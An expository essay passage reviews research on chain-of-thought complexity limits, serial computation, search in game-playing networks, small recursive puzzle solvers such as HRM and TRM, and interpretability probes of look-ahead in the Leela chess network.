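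Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with Boolean circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 circuits can even multiply and divide long numbers. Earlier work had shown that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0, given certain assumptions about how precisely they store numbers.

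Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits. Without a chain of thought, these transformers can solve only problems in AC0, which is like TC0 but without majority gates. AC0 circuits can't compute whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

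Their main theorem is that a constant-depth transformer with *T* steps of chain of thought can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can compute. In the proof, each token the transformer writes is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, the transformer looks up the next gate's two inputs, either in the original input or in the tokens it has already written, and applies the gate. Constant depth limits only the computation for each token, so the whole computation can be much deeper. With polynomially many steps, the transformer can solve every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve.

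A very short chain adds nothing in this sense. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can write only polynomially many different chains, and a constant-depth circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. The content of the tokens matters too. Earlier work found that models that wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning did no better than when they answered directly. Li and colleagues use their construction to explain that the dots don't help because they don't carry intermediate results forward.

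They tested the theory on four kinds of arithmetic problem. One was adding a list of numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a number such as seven, which is easy to do in parallel. The other three were composing permutations of five objects, squaring a number repeatedly and keeping the remainder each time, and working out the output of a circuit of logic gates. Complexity theorists believe these three can't be solved in constant depth.

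Composing permutations is like following five cups in a shell game through a long series of shuffles. Networks without a chain of thought were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing among the five cups. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle could solve the task with few layers. The same was true of the other two serial problems. On the addition task, shallow networks did well without a chain of thought when the lists weren't too long.

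A chain of thought also gives a network more to learn from, because the training examples contain the intermediate results as well as the answer. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training some networks to output the same intermediate results without receiving them back as input. These networks did better than those trained on answers alone, but on the three serial problems they still did much worse than networks that received their intermediate results as input. The improvement therefore depended on the extra steps, not just the extra information.

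### One long chain or many short ones

Test-time compute can also be used for many separate attempts followed by a vote. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, asked whether enough short attempts could replace a long one. Their problem uses a network of points joined by lines, with three points marked *s*, *t*₁ and *t*₂. Exactly one of *t*₁ and *t*₂ is connected to *s*, and the solver must say which.

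A transformer can always solve this problem with one polynomial-length chain of thought, because it can explore outwards from *s* until it reaches one of the two targets. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than chance as the problem grows. Each short chain amounts to a TC0 circuit, and counting the votes also takes only a TC0 circuit, so the whole procedure is still in TC0.

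The theorem assumes that TC0 does not contain all of L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists would probably be surprised if this were false, but nobody has proved it. The theorem is also about an extreme case, voting over chains whose length stays constant however large the problem gets. Real systems vote over chains of thousands of tokens.

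To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which each step is a query that returns the neighbours of one point. Suppose the points form two separate paths, each 100 lines long, with the marked points at the ends. In this model, 99 queries are always enough to find the answer, but with 49 or fewer, any method is right exactly half the time. With so few queries, voting can't help because no single attempt contains any information about the answer.

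In another construction, the route from *s* passes through a series of junctions, each with a short way and a long way to the next. A solver can't tell which is which until it has gone some distance. A single attempt with enough steps to cover a typical route nearly always succeeds. With somewhat fewer steps, an attempt succeeds only if it happens to choose the short way at many junctions, and the number of attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. This is true even when each attempt has more than enough steps to cover the shortest route.

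These finer results depend on the simplified model, which Mirtaheri and colleagues justify only heuristically. The results do fit their experiments with a small trained transformer and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Within a range of chain lengths, both of these models needed many more attempts to reach the same accuracy when the chain was slightly shorter.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

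Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) generalize from results like these in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling systems that change over time, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, a larger class than TC0 that allows a circuit's depth to grow, but only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Chain of thought can supply the serial steps, as can recurrence, which some small networks trained on puzzles use.

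Their clearest example is a cellular automaton called Rule 110. It starts with a row of cells, each either on or off, and works out each new row from the one before using eight fixed rules about neighbouring cells. The automaton can carry out any computation, so if inherently serial problems exist, no general method can find a distant row without working through most of the rows in between. They make a similar argument about colliding balls and other moving bodies, because balls can be arranged to work as a computer. They also prove that in some specially constructed decision problems, any approximately optimal strategy requires serial computation.

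Their fourth example, answering mathematical questions, has weaker support. Even a school word problem has quantities that depend on other quantities, so solving it resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is believed to be inherently serial. But most school problems involve only a handful of dependent steps, which a deep network might compute in a single pass. The experiments they cite are more persuasive. Aggarwal and Welleck found that on four sets of mathematics problems, longer reasoning chains beat majority voting over shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In the board game Hex, systems improved as they searched more of the game tree before each move.

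Liu and colleagues introduce their idea with Sudoku. They point out that many blanks in an easy grid can be filled in independently, whereas each blank in a hard one depends on others, and they claim that no algorithm can shortcut the process. Sudoku doesn't fit their definition very well, though, because a backtracking solver that has narrowed a cell down to 4 or 7 could try each number on a different computer. With enough computers, it could explore a whole tree of guesses in parallel. The number of computers may have to grow exponentially, so the amount of computation is at least as much of a problem as its order. Liu and colleagues concede that for problems harder than those in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, exponential computation dominates and serial computation is not the main obstacle.

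### From the theorems to real specialists

These limits all apply as problems grow indefinitely, but a real service handles inputs only up to some maximum size. A network could compose 1,024 permutations in ten rounds by combining neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on. Doubling the list adds only one round, so although no fixed number of rounds is enough for every length, a transformer with a few dozen layers may be deep enough for any list its users would enter. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for evaluating arbitrary circuits.

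The theorems also concern the worst cases of each size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method might handle most instances in practice, even for a problem that is inherently serial in general. But typical instances can also be hard, as random 3-SAT formulas are for DPLL near a ratio of 4.3 clauses per variable. Whether a particular specialist can avoid long computation depends on the cases people give it, which complexity theory doesn't determine.

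A larger gap lies between what a network can express and what it learns in training. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the circuit is already written into the network, with a description of the next gate stored at each position, and the theorem allows a different network for each input length. This shows that a chain of thought can execute a long procedure, but not how a network would learn one. Their experiments didn't test this either, because they designed the chains by hand and trained the networks to reproduce them. Liu and colleagues say they looked for theorems about training, found none, and couldn't prove any themselves. A little experimental evidence comes from Mirtaheri and colleagues, who trained transformers on connectivity problems by reinforcement learning and found that the chains gradually got longer without anyone designing the increase.

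Some tasks also don't need exact answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of testing whether a number is prime, which computers can do in polynomial time, while finding its factors remains hard. A service that needs only the coarser answer can avoid the harder computation. A weather forecast or a translation can be slightly wrong and still be useful. Inexact answers help less in tasks with strict checks, such as contest problems, where a program that fails one test may get no credit.

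Even if a specialist needs a long serial computation and training finds one, this gives it only the weakest of the four grades of machinery. Neither the three serial problems that Li and colleagues tested nor Rule 110 involves search. In the cup problem, for example, each arrangement follows from the last, so the network never has to compare two possibilities. Finding a route through a series of junctions is closer to search, but its states, moves and goal all belong to one task, so a network that did it well would have domain search at most. Nothing in these results requires a system to accept new goals.

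### Translating other problems into the puzzle

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and it includes many problems in scheduling, planning and circuit design. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a computer can translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. A solver that was fast on *every* formula would therefore be fast on all those problems too. This result might seem to imply that a network trained hard enough on one NP-complete puzzle has become a general problem solver.

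But someone has to translate the problem into a formula. Cook and Mitchell describe a translation for Yudkowsky's problem of finding two primes from their product, which starts with a circuit that multiplies two numbers. Each bit of the unknown primes and each gate's output becomes a variable, and the clauses require every gate to work properly and the circuit's output to equal the known product. For 200-bit primes, a simple multiplier needs 40,000 gates just to multiply the individual bits. A network trained on formulas with 50 variables cannot produce this translation, and it may not be able to process the resulting formula. Even if a person does the translation, this is at most retargetable search.

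The translated formulas also look very different from random ones. The factoring formula has essentially one solution and the rigid structure of a multiplier, and Cook and Mitchell thought that SAT solvers would do far worse on it than methods designed for factoring. For some distributions of 3-SAT formulas, solving them quickly on average would mean solving every problem in NP quickly on average, but the known way of building such a distribution gives one that Cook and Mitchell say is not "natural in any sense". They also cite a proof by Makowsky and Sharell that, if a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is true, then for some problems in NP every deterministic translation turns typical cases into formulas that are extremely rare under the usual random distributions. A network trained on random formulas could be excellent at those and still fail on most translated ones.

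## Experiments with small systems for games and puzzles

Closed games and puzzles are good for studying what networks learn from hard cases, because researchers can train a system on one task, vary the computation it uses and check every answer.

### Hex: more training in place of search

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine. He used AlphaZero, in which a program learns entirely from games against itself. Before each move, a tree search guided by the network finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to choose such moves without the search, which makes later searches stronger.

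Jones rated the networks in Elo points, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Adding one to the board's width multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

In these tests, every network searched a tree of 64 nodes before moving. Jones then varied the tree from one node to 512 for networks trained on the nine-by-nine board. With ten times as much training compute, a network could reach the same playing strength using about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. This trade-off held until the tree had shrunk to a single node, at which point the program plays the move its network suggests.

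Jones was surprised that one kind of computation could substitute for the other so easily, because he had expected improving play to take much less computation at test time than in training. He suggests that the two differ because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might arise. Ten times as much training therefore adds far more computation than it saves on one move, so it is worthwhile only if the program will make a great many moves. In Hubinger and colleagues' bit-counting model, tuning likewise has to cover all instances, while search has to cover only one.

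Performance also changed smoothly with computation and with board size. Jones had wondered whether it would jump, which might have meant that the network had reached a key insight. If hard positions in Hex force a network to develop a new kind of mechanism, the change doesn't show up in its rating. Jones warns that the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are very simple.

The networks that played without search were still trained on games in which they searched 64 nodes per move. Nine-by-nine Hex is also small enough that a network can learn to play it perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card. On larger boards, training a network to do without search might take too much computation to be practical.

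### Chess: learning from an engine's search

Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tried to train chess programs that do not search. They had Stockfish, a very strong search-based chess engine, evaluate positions from ten million games, then trained three kinds of transformer on the evaluations. The first predicts Stockfish's move. The second estimates the value of a position, so the program has to try every legal move and compare the resulting positions. The third estimates the value of each legal move from the current position.

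*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts the second and third kinds as searching one move deep. It reports that, in Ruoss and colleagues' work, this one-move search still beat predicting the move directly.

Ye and colleagues retrained all three kinds on much less data, using networks of about seven million parameters. With 10,000 games, the direct predictor solved 4% of a set of chess puzzles, and the two that compared moves solved 12% and 13%. With 100,000 games, the direct predictor solved 21%, the position evaluator 17% and the move evaluator 24%. Look-ahead helped less when there was more data, and the position evaluator ended up doing worse than the direct predictor. The move evaluator also had more training data, because each game gave it a separate label for every legal move. In the smaller experiment, it trained on 17 million labelled records and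 the others on about 660,000.

Ye and colleagues' own system, DiffuSearch, learns to predict how the game will continue. It receives the current position and fills in the next four moves and the three positions between them, all of which start as noise. In each of 20 rounds, it fills in everything, erases the parts it is least confident about and predicts them again from the rest. The program then plays the first move and discards the others. Because each part of the prediction can affect every other part, a predicted position three moves ahead can change the first move.

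Trained on 10,000 games, DiffuSearch solved 39% of the puzzles. The direct predictor solved only 7%, even when Ye and colleagues added Monte Carlo tree search with 100 simulations per move. The search was weak because it relied on a network that had learned to evaluate positions from very few games. Stockfish solved 99%, so the comparison doesn't show that chess programs can do without search.

These systems mostly stored the results of search rather than eliminating it. Stockfish searched from each training position, and the networks learned to reproduce its results and extend them to new positions. As with Jones's single-node players, the search took place before the game instead of during it.

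One of Ye and colleagues' experiments suggests that DiffuSearch also learned how moves change the board. A network trained without future moves chose Stockfish's move 22% of the time. Adding Stockfish's preferred continuations to the training data raised this to 41%. Continuations made of random moves, with the correct position after each one, raised it to 39%, but random moves paired with unrelated positions added almost nothing. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the effects of moves, not from storing Stockfish's longer plans.

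This doesn't settle whether the network searches. It produces one continuation and may never compare it with another, and predicting future positions may only have taught it to represent the current one better. The continuations were also unreliable. In the version trained on 10,000 games, only about half of the predicted fourth moves were legal.

### Two small networks that repeat themselves

Chess networks can store a great deal from millions of labelled positions. Other networks learn a puzzle from about a thousand examples and solve it by applying the same parameters many times.

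*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model with 27 million parameters, usually known as HRM. It keeps a fast state and a slow state, each a table of numbers with an entry for every cell of the puzzle. One network updates the fast state several times, each time using the puzzle, the previous fast state and the slow state. A second network then updates the slow state once. The model reads its proposed solution from the slow state.

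In the standard setting, each cycle runs the fast network twice and the slow network once. Wang and colleagues call two of these cycles a segment. The model runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the states the previous one ended with. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) calculates that 16 segments are equivalent to a network with 384 layers, although each of the two networks has only four.

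During training, a program compares the model's proposed solution with the correct one after every segment and immediately adjusts the parameters, without tracing errors back into earlier segments. The model therefore learns to improve whatever partial solution it has reached. Wang and colleagues didn't show it any intermediate steps.

HRM also learns to estimate whether to stop or continue. Wang and colleagues compare this to the way people think quickly about easy problems and slowly about hard ones. But Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM uses the stopping rule only in training, where it frees time for other puzzles. In the reported tests, every puzzle, easy or hard, gets all 16 segments.

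Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, replaces the two networks with one that has two layers and at most seven million parameters in its main versions. The slow state, on her account, is simply the current answer, and the fast state holds working notes that help to improve it. One segment goes as follows:

1. The network updates the notes six times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous notes.
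2. It updates the answer once, using the old answer and the new notes.
3. It does all of this three times.

A full run of 16 segments applies the same two layers 336 times. The model also learns to predict whether its current answer is correct, using a simpler output than HRM's. During training, it moves on to another puzzle once it predicts that the answer is correct. As with HRM, this stopping rule has no effect in the reported tests.

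A larger version of the network did worse on hard Sudokus. With four layers and fewer repetitions, it scored 79.5%, compared with 87.4% for the two-layer version. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfits, meaning that it memorizes features of the training puzzles that don't help with new ones, but says she has no theory to back this up. The result fits the argument that a network with limited space is more likely to learn one reusable procedure than to store many answers.

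### Scores on three kinds of puzzle

Wang and colleagues compiled a set of difficult Sudokus called Sudoku-Extreme. A solver that uses logic to avoid unnecessary guesses still backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times for a recent collection of handmade Sudokus. Maze-Hard consists of mazes on a 30-by-30 grid in which the shortest route takes more than 110 steps.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and some rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get the result exactly right. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

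Several groups improved on TRM in 2026. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) built in the fact that Sudoku digits are interchangeable, so swapping every 3 with every 7 in a puzzle swaps them in the solution too. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merged TRM's two states into one, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. The scores below are percentages.

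| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that answers at once | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Freinschlag and colleagues | 2 million | 93.7 | 88.8 | 45.3 | 7.1 |
| Glass and colleagues | 5–7 million | 91.2 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 8.3 |

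The transformer in the first row had the same training examples and number of parameters as HRM, but it couldn't repeat its computation. When it was trained on 3.8 million puzzles instead of 1,000, it still solved only 17% of the Sudokus. The extra examples did little to make up for the lack of repeated computation, as the theorems on serial computation suggest, although they don't prove this for a puzzle of fixed size.

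Some of the maze scores depend on how the data handles ties between equally short routes. A maze can have several shortest routes, but the benchmark accepts only the one its search program found. TRM's training code rotated and reflected the mazes together with their routes, so the new routes no longer followed that program's way of breaking ties. When Glass and colleagues recomputed the routes, TRM's best score rose to 94.5%, about the same as their own model's best. The gap between the two models in the table therefore isn't evidence that one is better at solving mazes.

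Glass and colleagues also list a successor that reaches 99.9% on Sudoku-Extreme. On ARC-AGI, the highest scores they mention for this family are 53.8% and 16.0%, from a model with twice as many layers as TRM and twice as much training as their own model.

### More steps and more attempts

The models in the table normally run for 16 segments in training and testing. Freinschlag and colleagues ran three of them for other lengths of time without retraining. The version of TRM they used accepts grids of different sizes but scores lower than the best version.

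| Sudokus solved (%) | 1 segment | 4 segments | 16 segments | 128 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2.0 | 49.4 | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| TRM | 2.5 | 55.5 | 72.0 | 79.8 |
| Freinschlag and colleagues | 16.1 | 77.3 | 93.7 | 98.8 |

All three models kept solving more puzzles as they ran for more segments, well past the number used in training. They must have learned a procedure that remains useful when it runs for longer, rather than a fixed sequence of 16 operations.

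Harder grids also tend to take longer. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) tested two related models that determine when to stop on about 42,000 puzzles. Stopping time rose with the number of times a conventional solver had to backtrack, but the correlations were modest, at 0.37 and 0.20, where 1 would mean exactly the same ordering.

Puzzles that are hard for a backtracking program may not be equally hard for a network. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) studied networks in which every cell of a grid repeatedly applies the same learned rule. The networks did worst on Sudokus of intermediate difficulty, those that took a backtracking program roughly 6 to 16 backtracks, and better on those that took 54 or more. They probably aren't running anything close to the program's algorithm.

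Another way to spend more computation is to make several attempts. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) adds random noise to TRM's states, runs it 100 times on the same puzzle and keeps the answer that TRM's stopping output rates most likely to be correct. This raised the Sudoku score from 87.3% to 98.75% without further training. *Resample the Answer* (2026) later confirmed that the stopping output ranks Sudoku answers almost perfectly.

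This procedure is a form of search in which training produced both the generator and the evaluator, and a person added only the loop around them. The search is still domain-specific, because the evaluator has learned to judge answers to only one kind of puzzle.

The method also worked much less well on mazes. At least one of the 100 attempts matched the benchmark's route in 96% of mazes, but picking the highest-rated attempt raised the score by less than a percentage point, to 84.5%. When any shortest route counted as correct, 98% of mazes had a correct attempt, but the method chose one in only 91%. A learned search can generate the right answer and still fail because its evaluator is poor.

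### What the ARC-AGI scores depend on

Extra steps matter much less on ARC-AGI. Wang and colleagues found that running HRM for longer barely helped, and suggest that most of these puzzles need only a few transformations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a released version of TRM scored 38.3% after its first round of updates and 40.5% after its fourth, and that two more rounds did not change the score.

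Much of the score came from voting over altered copies of each test puzzle. The standard procedure creates 1,000 variants by changing the colours and by moving, rotating or reflecting the grids. The model answers every variant, and a program reverses the changes and selects the most common answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that one attempt on the original grid gave 29.3%, while voting over 1,000 variants gave 40.0%. The voting relies on a person's knowledge that these changes usually leave the puzzle's rule intact.

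Developers use the same kind of knowledge in training. HRM and TRM learn Sudoku from a collection of 1,000 solved puzzles, but each puzzle comes with about 1,000 rearranged copies that preserve the rules, so the networks train on about a million examples.

HRM and TRM train on the demonstration grids for the ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles and learn a label for each puzzle. When they solve a test case, they receive the new grid and the puzzle's label, but not the demonstrations. In their most revealing test, Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones or with a blank, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that each label may work as a key that retrieves a stored program for its puzzle, though they didn't look inside the network to check.

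The model's training data did not include the answers to the test cases, so this is not cheating in the usual sense. But the model needs more training for each new rule, whereas a retargetable system would accept the rule, or demonstrations of it, as an input. This design therefore doesn't reach the third of the four grades of machinery, even on a benchmark meant to measure general intelligence.

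### Sudokus of other sizes

A person who understands Sudoku can also solve the four-by-four version, which uses the digits one to four and has two-by-two blocks. Freinschlag and colleagues trained HRM, TRM and their own model only on nine-by-nine grids and then tested them on other sizes.

HRM and TRM solved none of the 288 four-by-four puzzles. They couldn't run on sixteen-by-sixteen or twenty-five-by-twenty-five grids because they had no internal representation for symbols above nine. Freinschlag and colleagues' model solved 95% of the four-by-four puzzles. It filled in 52% of the empty cells correctly on the sixteen-by-sixteen grids and 31% on the twenty-five-by-twenty-five grids, which is much better than chance, but it completed none of these larger puzzles.

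Freinschlag and colleagues' conclusion that HRM and TRM never learned the rules of Sudoku is probably too strong. A hand-written solver with the positions of the nine-by-nine rows, columns and blocks fixed in its code would fail in the same way, even though it has the rules. The test does show that whatever the networks learned is tied to one layout. The better model's success extended only to smaller and much easier puzzles, not to larger ones.

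Before training, Freinschlag and colleagues had built in the knowledge that all symbols play the same role. So even this small amount of transfer came partly from this design choice, not just from pressure to solve hard cases.

### The comparison with language models

HRM and TRM attracted attention because they beat much larger language models. Wang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini scored zero on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard. In Freinschlag and colleagues' tests, the open language model GPT-OSS-20B solved every four-by-four Sudoku and about 22% of the nine-by-nine ones, but gave no usable answer for larger grids.

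The language models in these comparisons had to work out the solution in text and weren't allowed to write and run a solver program, a restriction that Freinschlag and colleagues state explicitly. A backtracking program that takes the grid's size as an input solves any nine-by-nine Sudoku and can at least attempt the larger ones. The results therefore show that small specialists were better than those models at carrying out a long puzzle computation internally, which doesn't establish that they were better at getting Sudokus solved.

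The comparison was already less favourable to TRM on ARC-AGI-1, where a program for one known puzzle is less useful. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own table includes a system built around the language model Grok 4 that scored 79.6%, while TRM scored 44.6%.

### Closed puzzles and open tasks

The Sudoku results are unusually clear evidence about hard instances. A network trained only on Sudoku grids solves nearly all of a set of puzzles on which a good conventional solver needs many guesses. It does so by repeating a small computation, with no sign of cross-domain reasoning. For closed puzzles like this one, hard cases show at most a need for search within the domain, not for general reasoning.

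Specialization even made one version of TRM worse at other tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets cells exchange information flexibly, with a layer built for a fixed number of cells. This raised TRM's Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%, its highest. But when trained on mazes, the same design solved none, while the version with attention solved 85%. This resembles Drexler's race car, although here a person chose the change that suited the network to its job.

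A single small network can still learn several kinds of puzzle. Glass and colleagues trained one on six kinds of pencil puzzle together, and by the end of training it solved about 84% of new examples. But all of the test puzzles belonged to those six kinds, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could solve another kind without training on it.

Someone who expects hard cases to produce generality can reply that these puzzles leave out most of what makes real work hard. A Sudoku grid contains every fact the solver needs, and the rules are the same in every training example. The answer has a fixed size, and correct solutions are easy to generate in large numbers. ARC-AGI changes mainly one of these conditions, by varying the rule from puzzle to puzzle. That change was enough to lower the scores, remove most of the benefit of extra steps, and require separate training on each puzzle's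 demonstrations.

Many jobs change all of these conditions. A programmer fixing a bug in a large system doesn't begin with a complete statement of the problem. They must decide which files to read, find out how an unfamiliar library behaves and perhaps ask what the user wanted. If a necessary fact is in neither the input nor the network's parameters, repeating the computation won't produce it. An AI system doing this work has to figure out what information it is missing and how to get it, and the answer to one question may determine the next. This is much closer to accepting new subproblems as inputs than anything HRM or TRM does.

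A small recurrent network could still handle a self-contained part of such a job. For example, it might fit deliveries into a timetable once someone had listed the vehicles, the deadlines and that day's road closures. But producing that list could be harder than the scheduling.

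## What researchers find inside networks trained on one task

Researchers can't tell from a network's score on Sudoku or Hex how it finds its answers, so they have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a case and producing an output. Several groups have done this for networks that play chess or Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

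### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model, usually a linear formula, that a researcher trains to read one fact from a network's activations. If it works, the fact is present in a form that later parts of the network could easily use, but they may not use it. An intervention tests whether they do by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers could recover the whole board from its activations using probes. When they edited the activations to flip one piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The network therefore tracks the current position and uses it to predict moves, but this isn't search.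 To find search, researchers have to look for future moves in the activations.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, and still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Like the networks that learned from Stockfish, it learned from the results of search, in this case tree searches by an earlier version.

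Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which simple rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500.

In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues suspected that it stores information about the player's second move in the activations for the square where the moved piece will land, and they tested this in three ways.

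They changed one detail of each position, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, copying the landing square of the player's *second* move reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Even the most sensitive of the squares with no obvious connection to the solution averaged only a drop from 50% to about 37%.

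Second, they examined the network's attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head often carried information from the square where the second move lands back to the square where the first move lands. A single number controls this link, and the network has about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one number to zero reduced the odds of the correct move at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18% would.

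Third, they trained a probe to predict the player's second move from the activations, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random parameters, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned, not from the probe.

This is good evidence that the network computes a consequence of its move before choosing it. It isn't yet evidence of domain search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. They also make no claim about ordinary positions. Their selection favoured puzzles in which the player sacrifices a piece, and the results were weaker for other puzzles.

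Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for the missing comparison between lines of play in 609 puzzles where Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disturbing the square where the player's second move would land in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. A network that compared the two lines would behave this way, so this comes closer to domain search.

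Cruz also followed single lines further, up to the seventh move counting both players' moves (the player's fourth). The probe predicted this move poorly, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead. The attention head that links the player's first two moves also carried information from later ones. But it mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and in some types of puzzle no single head mattered much. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

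### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report thousands of positions in which the same Leela network looks ahead and finds the winning move but does not play it.

Sandmann and colleagues adapted a technique called the logit lens, which shows the move a network would choose at each layer if the remaining layers added nothing. Leela's choices generally improve with depth. The first layer alone plays at a rating of about 600 and the full network at about 2,270. But in some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer chooses the winning move and the full network chooses a worse one.

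To study the forgotten puzzles, they applied Jenner and colleagues' filters but kept puzzles that Leela forgot instead of puzzles it solved. They also required Leela to find all the player's later moves after being given the first. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones from the same filters. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and Leela chooses a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, in 68%.

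Look-ahead still seems to work in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' tests and found the same patterns as in solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Probes could still read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the link between the two landing squares lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even the original 5.8% depended on look-ahead. An early layer is also unlikely to have found the right move by luck, because 63% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last component of the last layer.

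Leela has a second output that estimates who is winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move Leela chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. They used hand-written formulas from an old version of Stockfish to score moves on things like the safety of the player's king and the threats each side makes. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, and later layers increasingly favoured moves that reduced danger. They then steered Leela by adding a fixed pattern to its activations that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and on a separate, unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random patterns of the same size had much less effect.

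The steering result shows that the safety preference influences these moves, but it probably overstates how many finished solutions the preference was suppressing. The same steering also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Most forgotten puzzles reward a sacrifice, so any push towards attacking moves will solve some of them, with or without look-ahead. The stronger evidence for an override is that the network has a working look-ahead mechanism and that the correct move disappears at the very end.

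Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training would have rewarded Leela's wrong moves on the forgotten puzzles. Leela learns to match the moves that tree search examines most, so they ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search spent 93% of its visits on the correct move. Training would therefore have rewarded that move if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. In ordinary games the safe move is usually right, and a preference for safe moves that raises the average score can persist even if it causes mistakes in rare positions.

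Finding that a specialist network searches does not show that the search determines its answers. Training may produce the search that hard cases need but still let a heuristic override it on some of those cases. Something similar may happen in written reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that when language models played four-in-a-row, the depth of their search explained none of the differences in performance after controlling for its breadth.

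It also makes failures harder to interpret. Someone who saw only Leela's moves in the forgotten puzzles might conclude that it can't look ahead at all. When Sandmann and colleagues switched the tree search back on, the full engine found the forgotten moves if it had enough time, but it needed more search because the last layer ranked other moves higher.

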